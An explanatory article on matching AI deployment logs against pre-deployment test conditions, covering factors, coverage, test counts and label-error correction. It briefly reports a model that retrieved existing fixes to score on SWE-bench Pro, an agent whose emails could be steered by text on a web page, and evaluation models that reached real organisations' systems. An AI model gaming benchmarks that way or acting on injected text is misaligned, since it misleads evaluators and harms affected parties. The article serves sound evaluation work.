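# Comparing deployment logs with pre-deployment tests to find untested conditions

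## What it means for a system to be used outside its tested conditions

Before releasing an AI system, developers run it on a set of tests and examine what it does. After release, the system usually keeps a log of how people use it, including their prompts, the files they attach, and the tools it calls. Comparing deployment logs with pre-deployment tests means checking which logged uses are unlike any of the tests, and how many there are.

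The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a counterpart. Chatbot conversations rarely match word for word, so almost no logged use has a counterpart if the wording must be identical, but every use has one if it is enough that someone typed text and the model replied. A practical solution is to describe tests and uses by the same short list of properties and match them on those properties.

A *factor* is one such property, such as the language, the length of the conversation, or the tools available. A *condition* is a combination of factor values, for example a conversation in Spanish that lasts over 20 turns, with write access to the user's files. Listing every combination of the chosen factors' values gives a table in which each *cell* is one condition. Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant and records four languages, three bands of conversation length, and whether the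 assistant may change the customer's account. The table then has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, and each test or logged conversation falls into exactly one of them.

The number of tests in a cell is its *support*. The *tested envelope* is the set of cells whose support reaches a stated minimum, and the *untested share* is the fraction of logged use that falls outside it. The minimum is a judgement, and setting it too low can miss failures. If the assistant fails 5% of the time in some condition, a single test there has a 95% chance of passing, and thirty independent tests still have about a 21% chance of all passing (0.95 to the power 30).

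Conditions have to be combinations of factors because a system can be used within its limits on each factor separately but outside them on the pair. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Spanish among the 12 languages of Llama 4, a family of openly downloadable models, and images among its inputs, but restricts image understanding to English. A Spanish question about a photograph is therefore outside what Meta declares, although separate counts of languages and input types would not show this.

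### Four sets that are easy to confuse

The tested envelope is one of four sets of conditions that people tend to confuse. The second is the declared operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system's makers design and declare it to work. Engineers of self-driving cars call this the *operational design domain*. The third is the set of conditions covered by the training data, and the fourth is observed use, the conditions recorded in the log. The four overlap heavily in most systems, but any two can differ.

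Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on 200 languages and declares support for 12, so the training data extend well beyond the declared domain. The declared range can also be wider than the tested one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for another open model, gives a maximum input of 256,000 tokens (word fragments), but the one long-input result it reports comes from a test at 128,000. Training and testing conditions can differ too. According to The Decoder, Llama 4 processed up to 48 images at once during pre-training, and Meta reported good results in later evaluations with up to eight. The copy of the model card on NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct* page gives the tested number as five, so even a developer's own accounts of what it tested may not agree.

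Observed use can fall outside each of the other sets. Gemma 4's training data stop at January 2025, so a question about a later event falls outside them. Llama 4 supports 12 languages, and Polish is not one of them, but users can still write to it in Polish. Google DeepMind ran all its safety tests on Gemma 4 without safety filters, so a company that adds a filter is using the model in a condition those tests did not include, though quite possibly a safer one.

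Sometimes a whole kind of use lacks a good test. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarising, technical help and reviewing someone's work. It found well-matched benchmarks for only four of them.

Makers of self-driving cars have a stronger reason to keep the sets of conditions apart, and they have drawn some of the clearest distinctions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) uses the term "target operational domain" for the real-world conditions a system may meet. This domain is wider than the declared one, and designers are responsible for switching the system off outside the declared part. A car can hand control back to the driver, but a downloaded language model has no comparable switch unless someone builds one around it.

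A condition's presence in the declared domain or the training data does not show that the model can handle it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the declared domain and appears in a few training images, yet the model may still not have learned it. A held-out test set does not necessarily help either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats training, validation and test sets alike as samples that developers draw during development. If all three come from one collection, a condition missing from that collection is missing from all three.

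### The residue of testing

The comparison is older than language models. Software testers have long measured *coverage*, the fraction of a program's code that the tests execute, and they seldom reach 100%. In *Residual Test Coverage Monitoring* (1999), Pavlopoulou and Young argued that a tester who releases a program anyway assumes that the unexecuted code, or residue, either can never run or runs so rarely that it has negligible effect on quality. Some residue is unavoidable because no procedure can determine exactly which paths through a program are impossible. Young adds on a University of Oregon page that avionics testers may have to justify the assumption explicitly for each unexecuted block. Elsewhere it tends to stay implicit, as when a team sets a target of 90% coverage without stating what it assumes about the other 10%.

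Pavlopoulou and Young's tool could check this assumption. It uses probes, which are small instructions that record when a given block of code has run. The tool puts a probe in every block, runs the tests, then rebuilds the program with probes only in the blocks that the tests did not reach. After release, these probes record nothing as long as users run only tested code, so any recorded run is evidence against the assumption. They considered this evidence valuable even when the software had worked correctly, because it shows that the developers were wrong about how people use the program.

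Removing the other probes also reduces the slowdown, because tests reach the most frequently run code first. A small sorting program took 24 seconds without probes and 55 with a probe in every block. By the third round only six blocks still carried probes, and the program took 20 seconds with or without them. However, Pavlopoulou and Young took these timings in a laboratory, on four Java programs of 55 to 4,000 lines, and did not release anything to users. They therefore showed that the assumption can be checked with an acceptable slowdown, but not how often it fails. They also pointed out that when a probe fires, developers still have to work out how to reproduce what the user did, and that collecting the user's input to help them would raise confidentiality problems.

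Their approach carries over to AI systems if the residue consists of untested conditions instead of unexecuted lines of code. A language model runs much the same code whatever someone types, so a list of unexecuted lines would be short and nearly meaningless. The untested conditions are the cells outside the tested envelope, and a logged use that falls in one of them is equivalent to a probe firing.

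### How much of real use do tests miss?

In *Behavioral Execution Comparison* (2017), Wang, Brun and Orso measured the gap between tests and field use for four Java systems. For JetUML, an editor for software diagrams, students in an online master's programme, most of them professional developers, recorded themselves using it for a course project, and 83 of the 147 recordings were usable. The other three systems, Commons IO, Commons Lang and Log4j, were libraries, which are code that other programs call. For each library, the researchers took five open-source projects that depend on it and ran those projects' own test suites in place of field use. Test suites are a weaker source than real users because they contain only what some developer thought of.

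They then described every execution in four ways:

- the statements it ran;
- the methods (named blocks of code) it ran;
- the mutants it exposed, a mutant being a copy of the program with one deliberate fault;
- its temporal invariants, here short sequences of up to three consecutive method calls.

The measure was the same each time. Let *F* be the set of items that occur in the field and *T* the set that occur in the tests. The one-way difference is

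*D* = |*F* ∖ *T*| / |*F*|

or, in words, the number of items that occur in the field and not in the tests, divided by the number that occur in the field. The developers' own tests gave these results:

| System | Statements missed | Methods missed | Mutants missed | Temporal invariants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetUML | 13.0% | 15.4% | not measured | 80.5% |
| Commons IO | 0.5% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 35.4% |
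| Commons Lang | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| Log4j | 10.8% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| Average | 6.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 52.6% |

A measure of untested use should count the code that ran in the field but not in the tests, and ignore the reverse. On average, 60.7% of the statements that the tests ran never ran in the field, which is harmless for this purpose, but a symmetric measure of overlap would count it as a fault. When Wang and colleagues added automatically generated tests to JetUML's suite, the suite improved: the share of field statements that the tests missed fell from 13.0% to 10.9%. Yet the symmetric overlap between tests and field got worse, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%, because the new tests also ran code that no user had touched.

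The generated tests did little to close the larger gap. EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests to reach more code, raised Commons Lang's statement coverage to 97.1%, but the suite still missed 22.4% of the invariants seen in the field, down from 24.3%. The share of missed mutants did not change. (This part excluded Log4j, whose version was incompatible with EvoSuite.) More coverage could not help much, because JetUML's users mostly differed from the tests by performing tested operations in an untested order. Every JetUML test that copied something pasted it immediately, but some users copied, then cut, then pasted. Some users chose Undo as soon as they opened the program, which crashed it. That defect showed up in the invariants but not in the coverage figures.

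### The gap depends on the description

For each system, every column of that table describes the same tests and the same field use. Commons Lang's tests missed almost none of the statements that ran in the field, but about a quarter of the sequences of calls. So an untested share means very little without the factors behind it.

Describing conditions in more detail tends to increase the share of use that counts as untested. Suppose a cell needs at least 30 tests to count as tested, and the Spanish cell has 40. The team then adds write access as a factor and finds that 38 of those tests ran without it and 2 with it. Any logged use in Spanish with write access now moves from tested to untested. No use can move the other way, because neither part of a split cell can have more tests than the whole had. With the minimum held fixed, adding factors can only raise the untested share or leave it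 unchanged, so a team could keep the share small by recording few factors.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the term *novelty* for data that appear to lie within the declared domain only because the description lacks a parameter that would have placed them outside it. The same can happen with an AI agent. Its tests may include reading web pages and sending email, but never sending email after reading a page, when text on the page could influence what the agent sends. If this happens in deployment, a log that records which tools the agent used, but not their order, will show nothing unusual.

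A factor is worth recording if the system might plausibly behave differently when that factor changes, and judging this requires knowledge of the system. With enough factors recorded, every use is unique and the untested share reaches 100%. Wang and colleagues make the same point about software, where a complete trace of every instruction would show differences that don't affect behaviour.

The formula counts each kind of item once, however often it occurs. If a log holds 20 conditions and the tests missed 5 of them, the one-way difference over conditions is 25%. If those 5 account for 30 of 1,000 uses, the untested share of uses is 3%. Frequency seems to matter for getting people to act. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *Productive Coverage*, hid coverage information during about 29,000 code reviews at Google and found no evidence that showing it led developers to cover more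 code. Their replacement points developers to untested code that resembles code that is well tested or runs often in production.

### Untested is not the same as unsafe

None of these measures shows whether the system did the right thing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The paper concludes only that the test sets "do not represent ordinary traffic", which is all the comparison supports. Whether a model fails more often on unfamiliar inputs is a separate empirical question.

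Tests can also run a system under some condition without checking that it behaves correctly. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) warn that coverage shows only that a test executed a line, not that it tested the line correctly. In *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites*, Tiwari, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give an example from PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files. Seven tests execute a method that looks up the name of a font, and all seven still pass if the method's body is replaced with an instruction to return nothing. In a realistic workload, the program called this method 650 times. For a language model, the equivalent is a test whose grader accepts wrong answers.

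Even a sound test covers only the inputs it uses. Wang and colleagues examined artificial faults that field use exposed but the tests did not. They found that 83% of these faults were in lines the tests had never run, and the other 17% were in lines the tests had run without triggering the fault.

A comparison of logs with tests therefore places a use in a row of the table below. Finding the column takes evidence about behaviour.

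| | System behaves well | System behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | The tests pass, and users get the same behaviour. | The tests run the condition and overlook the fault, as the seven PDFBox tests would, or they find a weakness and the developers release the system anyway. |
| **Untested** | A probe fires in code that no test reached, and the code works correctly. | A JetUML user chooses Undo as the first action, and the program crashes. |

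## Recording the conditions under which a system was tested

A record of tested conditions is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor. Developers need this table before they look at any deployment logs. The table also needs a column for the result, so that developers can exclude tests that crashed or that nobody could grade when they count how many tests covered each combination of factors.

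### Choosing the factors

A factor must plausibly affect the system's behaviour, and developers must be able to read its value from both the tests and the logs. For example, a chatbot might answer a child differently from an adult, but if the logs don't include users' ages, developers can't sort the logged conversations by age. When a factor is missing from the logs, developers can start logging it, infer it from something they already log, or list it as a known gap.

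For a language model, or for an agent (a model that takes actions with tools), the usual candidates are:

| Factor | What to record | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A category from a fixed list, such as "refund request" | Using broad categories for tests and narrow ones for logs |
| Language | The language of the input and of the required answer | Recording the language of the user's menus |
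| Length | The size of everything the model receives, including files | Counting only what the user typed |
| Number of turns | User messages before the response under test | Testing single questions and assuming that long conversations go the same way |
| Tools and permissions | Each available tool, and whether it can read data or change it | Recording the tool's name without its permissions |
| System prompt | The version of the developer's standing instructions to the model | Editing the prompt without giving it a new version number |
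| Sampling and reasoning settings | How randomly the model picks words, and how much it may reason first | Recording the requested setting when the model received another |
| Access route | The chat interface or the API (the connection through which programs call the model), and the company that runs the model | Treating all routes to one model as the same |
| User group | Customers, staff or another group that the log can identify | Guessing the group from the topic |
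| Run time | The time limit, and how long the agent worked | Leaving out runs that hit the limit |
| State of outside systems | Internet access, memory limits, the contents of connected databases | Assuming that the test environment matches its description |

Every row should also give the model version, because a new version is strictly a new system with no tests yet.

The columns need definitions precise enough that two people would fill them in the same way. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of how researchers design benchmarks, shows how detailed such definitions can be. Its language field covers the natural languages in a task's inputs, instructions and required answers, but excludes programming syntax and translations that exist only for display. It counts a system as an agent only if the system acts through tools or on an environment, so a model that only writes code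 for the grader to run does not qualify.

Task is probably the hardest column to define, because people can describe the same activity at many levels of detail. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes a hierarchy that divides broad domains into narrower ones, perhaps starting from an official classification of industries. In its example, without a shared hierarchy, one study of household agents might fall under "household, object manipulation, indoor" and another under "household, navigation", so the two match only at the top level. Comparing tests with logs has the same problem if one team labels the tests and another labels the logs.

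Broad task labels can also hide large gaps. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, describe a claim that a system shows little bias in clinical patient care, when nearly all the tests concerned electronic medical records. They propose declaring the operating environment before testing begins, including who will use the system, how, and what is out of scope. People who know the subject and people who know how the organisation uses the system both take part. Declaring these conditions early also helps because a team that chooses them after seeing the results can choose the ones that make its coverage look better.

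Hollek and colleagues instead measure coverage by counting acceptance criteria, which are requirements that a grader can check against a single response. For a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak, one criterion is that it must ask about a patient's vaccination status if the status is unknown. The coverage figure is the share of criteria that the tests exercise, weighted by how bad a failure would be. This figure cannot replace a count of conditions, because short English conversations could exercise every criterion without testing any Spanish. The two work well together, because the criteria define what a pass means in each cell.

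### How driving and aviation describe conditions

Engineers in driving and aviation start from standard lists of factors. Under the SAE J3016 standard, which defines terms for driving automation, an operational design domain (ODD) can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and can require the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503, published in 2023, covers how to specify an ODD for test scenarios.

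Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Clausthal University of Technology adapted the ISO structure to aircraft in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. Their model is a tree with three main branches. The environment branch covers weather, airborne particles, connectivity and light. The static branch includes landing pads, trees and buildings. The dynamic branch covers the drone itself and any intruding drones. The ends of the branches hold values. For example, rainfall ranges from none to cloudburst, and each grade has its own measurable properties.

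A list like this becomes useful for comparison when a program can check a log against it. The DLR method gets there in four steps:

1. Engineers build the tree and give each item a permitted range. This describes the operational domain of the whole aircraft.
2. They select narrower ranges for the machine-learning component. These form its ODD, which might include daytime and exclude night even if the aircraft can fly at both times.
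3. Their software exports the ODD as a text file that lists the lower and upper bound of each item.
4. A script turns each bound into a trigger in RTLola, a language for checking streams of data. RTLola then reads a flight log and reports each point at which a value crosses a bound.

The team tried this on a drone with a camera that detects people on a landing pad. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll of up to 10 degrees either way, which were the conditions in which the engineers had recorded the training images. Outside that altitude range, people would look too small or too big. RTLola found an altitude violation in a real flight log. In a separate simulation, the researchers deliberately pushed an airliner outside its limits and confirmed that the monitor detected it. Both trials show that the process works from model to log,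 but neither measured how often aircraft leave their ODD.

Most of the difficulty was in matching names and units. The drone's software wrote dozens of log files, and the four factors were spread over at least two of them. The ODD gave height in metres, while the log gave it in millimetres above sea level, so comparing them required converting the units and adding the height of the ground. The researchers matched the fields by hand. Chatbot developers face the same problem when the test record has a column for "long conversation" and the log has only a list of timestamped messages.

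Some factors have no field in the log. Torens and colleagues mention cloudiness and whether an area is urban, which no single sensor measures. Following earlier work on driving, a high-level factor like these can be defined by a rule over measurable ones, so that "light rain" means droplets below a stated size and a rain rate below a stated level. If no sensor can determine whether a condition holds, Torens and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the aircraft is inside its ODD, and that the component is therefore not safe to use. A chatbot's developers may not want to call their system unsafe for this reason, but they should at least count uses whose conditions they can't determine as unknown, not as tested.

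The record of the tested envelope has to include the number of tests run under each condition as well as the limits, because a declared range of 20 to 50 metres does not show whether engineers ran a thousand tests at 45 metres or none. Sun writes in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* that developers must explore the ODD and test it well before release, and that existing research does not express the ODD quantitatively.

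Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying heavily on human-chosen factors to describe operating conditions leads to false confidence. People choose factors that matter to people, such as fog and rain, but an image-recognition model receives arrays of numbers and may fail under quite different conditions. They give the example of a model that labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that no list of weather and road types would predict. They think engineers should examine the trained model to find out where it works, but say they don't know how feasible this is.

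The objection applies to language models too, and it is a good reason to treat a list of factors as a hypothesis about what affects the system. If failures within a cell tend to share a condition that no column records, the table needs another column. Developers can also check whether a factor matters by repeating the same tests with only that factor changed.

### Factors outside the prompt

Experiments of this kind show that recording only the prompts leaves out a good deal. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API, which most benchmark tests use, and through the chat interface, which most people use. They compared seven systems on nine benchmarks covering general ability, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user).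 They ran each prompt five times by each route, always in a new conversation. They disabled memory, switched off tools where they could, and submitted the prompts to both routes within seconds of each other.

Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. Repeated runs of the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9% against 94.8%). Some individual differences were much larger. On the sycophancy benchmark, where a higher score means less sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% through the interface. A few differences went the other way. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher through the interface on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Because the differences varied in size and direction, no single correction would convert an API score into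 an interface score.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the interface's behaviour by changing the API's settings. Adding approximate copies of the companies' system prompts made repeated runs about as inconsistent as they were in the interface, but only reduced the average size of the accuracy gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average ignores the direction of each gap and covers five of the systems, so it is larger than 3.4.) Changing the randomness settings did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing the reasoning budget significantly affected it in only one of eight.

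The main caveat is that the researchers could match the models only approximately. The companies do not reveal which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, the chat interface uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. This matters a great deal for explaining the gap, but less for filling in a table of conditions. Whether the cause is a hidden filter or a different checkpoint, tests through the API did not measure quite what users of the interface received. The table should therefore include a column for the access route, and a team whose users all work through a chat interface should run at least some of its tests there.

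An agent's results also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, that used the same model, tasks and supporting software but different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. The main effect of raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources was to prevent crashes. Beyond that, the extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

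Access to outside information can have a larger effect. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are a vendor's figures, and Cursor made both changes together, so the effect of each is unknown. Even so, internet access belongs in the record, even when the task and the prompt stay the same.

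Some settings have a more visible effect on scores than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompt wording and randomness settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce on so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, changing the scaffold (the software that gives an agent its prompts and tools) made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A team that can record only a few settings would do better to record the scaffold than the exact prompt wording. However, the GPQA-Diamond experiment was small, so it is only weak evidence that prompt wording and randomness settings have no effect.

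### Conditions as run, not as planned

The values in the table should come from what happened during each test, because configuration files and test plans describe what was intended, and the actual test can differ without anyone noticing. Epoch AI found an example with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. When requests reached Amazon's servers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the reasoning setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A record copied from the test plan would list three tested conditions when there was only one.

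Epoch AI also found that some providers cut answers off before they reached the advertised length. A tester who asked such a provider for long answers would have tested shorter ones. Testers may also complete only part of a test set. For example, OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble.

Anthropic's experiment on computing resources began with a mismatch of this sort. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the system behind the official leaderboard allowed brief excesses, so the same specification produced different test conditions. A mismatch can also have consequences much more serious than a wrong score. Models in misconfigured tests that staff believed to be offline reached the systems of real organisations, according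 to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026).

Developers can avoid much of this by having the test software record what it observes. It can save the model version that the provider reports, the tools that the agent could actually call, and the length of the input after the system has added its own text. To check a setting such as internet access, the software can try to open an outside connection at the start of each run, which gives better evidence than a line in a configuration file. If the observed value differs from the planned one, the test belongs in the cell for the observed value.

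### How many tests make a condition tested?

The minimum support for a cell depends on how high a failure rate the developers want to rule out. If the system fails a fraction *p* of the time in some condition, the probability that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no failures:

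*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, *n* passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Five passes are therefore consistent with a system that fails almost half the time. For more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound, so halving it takes about twice as many tests.

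The formula applies only when every test passes. One failure in 59 tests raises the bound from 5% to about 8%, and bringing it back to 5% takes 93 tests in total, with no further failures. A cell with failures still counts as tested, so developers should record the number of failures next to the number of tests.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble what users do in that condition. Running one Spanish question 59 times gives a good estimate of how often the system fails on that question but very little information about its performance in Spanish, so it is safer to count distinct inputs. Repeats are still useful because the same input can pass once and fail the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single-run benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.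 Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

A workable support rule counts distinct inputs whose tests finished under the recorded condition and produced a gradable result. The minimum count depends on how much harm a failure could do. A team might accept 59 tests where the assistant only answers questions, and require 299 where it can change a customer's account. The more cells a team checks, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. If 27 cells each had a true failure rate of 5%, the team should expect about one to pass 59 tests without a failure.

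### An example with 27 cells

Consider a hypothetical support assistant whose developers ran 2,000 tests before release. They recorded three factors: language (English, Spanish or other), length (short, medium or long) and tools (none, read-only or write). With three values each, these give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. Assume that the model version, system prompt and access route are the same in the tests and in deployment, so that they add no further cells. The tests fall as follows:

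| Language and length | No tools | Read-only | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 59 or more | 59 or more | 59 or more |
| English, medium | 59 or more | 59 or more | 59 or more |
| English, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish, short | 59 or more | 5 | 0 |
| Spanish, medium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, medium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

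Eight of the 27 cells contain tests. The tested envelope includes all eight if one test per cell is enough, but only seven if the minimum is 59, because the cell for short Spanish conversations with read-only tools has only 5 tests. Even if all 5 passed, the failure rate in that cell could be as high as 45%.

The developers ran 2,000 tests, enough to give each of the 27 cells 59 tests (27 × 59 = 1,593). A stricter minimum of 299 for the nine cells with write access would have raised the total to 3,753, so they would have had to add tests or decide which conditions mattered most. That decision depends on how people use the assistant, which developers cannot learn from the test record.

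## Turning deployment logs into comparable records

Developers can compare a deployment log with the test record once both have the same columns. A raw log is usually a stream of messages, tool calls and timestamps, so developers first choose what one row stands for. They then copy the factors the system already recorded, label the rest with software, and check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Choosing the unit

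A row can stand for a message, a conversation, an agent's run (everything it does between receiving a task and stopping) or a user, and the choice changes what share of the rows each condition makes up. Suppose a log holds 100 conversations, 90 with 2 responses each and 10 with 40 each. The long conversations make up 10% of the rows if each row is a conversation, but 69% (400 of 580) if each row is a response.

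*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. The researchers sampled conversations in two ways. To study general use, they drew conversations at random, so long and short ones had equal weight. To compare languages, they drew model responses at random and kept one per conversation, which made longer conversations more likely to be included. Both methods are reasonable, but a share of conversations from one sample is not comparable with a share from the other.

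For a chatbot, the best unit is usually a single response together with everything that came before it, because that is what most tests grade. This unit also works when a conversation changes condition partway through. If a user switches from English to Spanish, the later responses go in the Spanish cells and the earlier ones stay in the English cells. For an agent, the whole run is usually a better unit, since one instruction can lead to hundreds of model calls that together produce the result. Developers can count users instead if they want to know how many people ever encounter an untested condition. Whatever the unit, each row should carry a code for the customer, so that developers can tell later whether many rows came from one source.

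### Filling in the columns

Logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026). A short program can calculate the number of turns, input length and run time from these records. Tools need more care, because a list of calls includes only the tools an agent used, not all the tools it could have used. For example, an agent with permission to delete files had write access even if it never deleted any.

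Analysts usually have to infer a conversation's task and language from its text. Clio does this by having a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answer a set question about each conversation. The wording needs to be precise. For language, the instructions are to list the main human languages, exclude programming languages, ignore anything before the user's first request, and give full names instead of codes. Software then checks that the answers are real languages. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a whole Clio run on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, so checking the labels by hand is likely to cost far more than producing them.

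For their own check, they compared 200 conversations with the model's summaries. Half were a random sample, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random half and 98% of the flagged half. With only 100 random conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 93% runs from about 86% to 97%. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A labeller with this fault would undercount tasks in long conversations, where the 27-cell example has no tests.

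The labeller used on the logs also has to label the tests, even though the tests' authors already know what each test is about. Suppose 10% of the tests and 10% of the logged uses concern billing, and the labeller recognises 80% of billing questions and never mistakes anything else for one. If the tests keep their authors' labels, billing appears to make up 10% of tests but 8% of use, even though the true shares are equal. Running the labeller on both gives 8% for each. The authors' labels are still useful for measuring how often the labeller is wrong.

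Some errors remain even when the same labeller is used for both sets. If it mistakes Catalan for Spanish in both, Catalan conversations end up in a well-tested Spanish cell, which hides any gap in Catalan testing. Users also write with typos, slang and unfinished sentences that tests often lack, so the labeller may do worse on the log than on the tests. The hand check should therefore include rows from both, and the labeller should be able to answer "unclear" instead of guessing.

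### Correcting for label errors

For a rare condition, wrong labels can easily outnumber right ones. Two rates describe a labeller that looks for one condition. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *false positive rate*, *f*, is the share of all other uses that it flags by mistake. If the condition's true share of traffic is *π*, the share that the labeller flags is

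*q* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

and solving for the true share gives

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a labeller has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and it flags 3% of traffic. The share of traffic that should be flagged is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%, and about two-thirds of the flags are correct.

The result is much worse if the true share is 0.1%. In 100,000 conversations there are 100 real cases, and the labeller finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. In total it flags about 1.1% of traffic, and only about 8% of those flags are right.

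| True share | Share flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 2.2% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

The flagged share never falls below 1%, however rare the condition is, so a team that treated every flag as correct would report about 1% for a condition that nobody used.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of *f*. If a reviewer reads 100 conversations outside the condition and finds one false positive, the true rate could be from less than 0.1% to about 5%. This uncertainty matters little when the labeller flags 30% of traffic. When it flags only 1.1%, a false positive rate of 1% implies a true share of about 0.1%, but a rate of 0.5% implies nearly 0.7%. An estimate of *f* above 1.1% would make the corrected share negative.

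In such cases, it's better to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If about 8% of the sampled flags are correct, about 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations are real cases, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimated total of 100. This method doesn't require *f*, but it still requires the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because a random sample of unflagged conversations will contain almost no real cases. Developers can measure it on tests written for that condition, although the labeller will probably be more accurate on tidy tests than on real conversations.

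Error rates also vary by subject. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Applying a single pair of error rates to the whole log would overcorrect some cells and undercorrect others, so the hand check should measure the rates separately for at least the main languages and tasks.

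### Sampling the log

A program can extract metadata from every logged use, while labels from a model or a person often cover only a sample. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the probability that a random sample of 100,000 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

About 37% of samples of 100,000 conversations contain no case of a condition that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that an event has to be about three times as common to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. These figures assume that the labeller recognises every case. If it recognises only 90% of them, the chance of finding the once-in-100,000 condition falls from 63% to 59%.

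One logged case shows that people use the system under that condition, but not how often. A single case in 100,000 conversations is consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 18,000. An empty cell is also only weak evidence that a condition doesn't occur, because the conditions a sample misses can have a noticeable combined probability, known as the missing mass.

Where metadata can identify a rare condition, developers can sample it more heavily. They might label every conversation with write access and 1 in 100 of the others, then count each labeled conversation without write access as 100 when they calculate shares. Anthropic used a similar approach in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. According to Tamkin and colleagues, staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model had operated a computer.

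The dates of the sample also matter. Their figures on general use come from a million conversations between 17 and 24 October 2024. A sample that size gives precise shares of each kind of use for that week, but it can't show what students ask during exams or what accountants ask at the end of the tax year.

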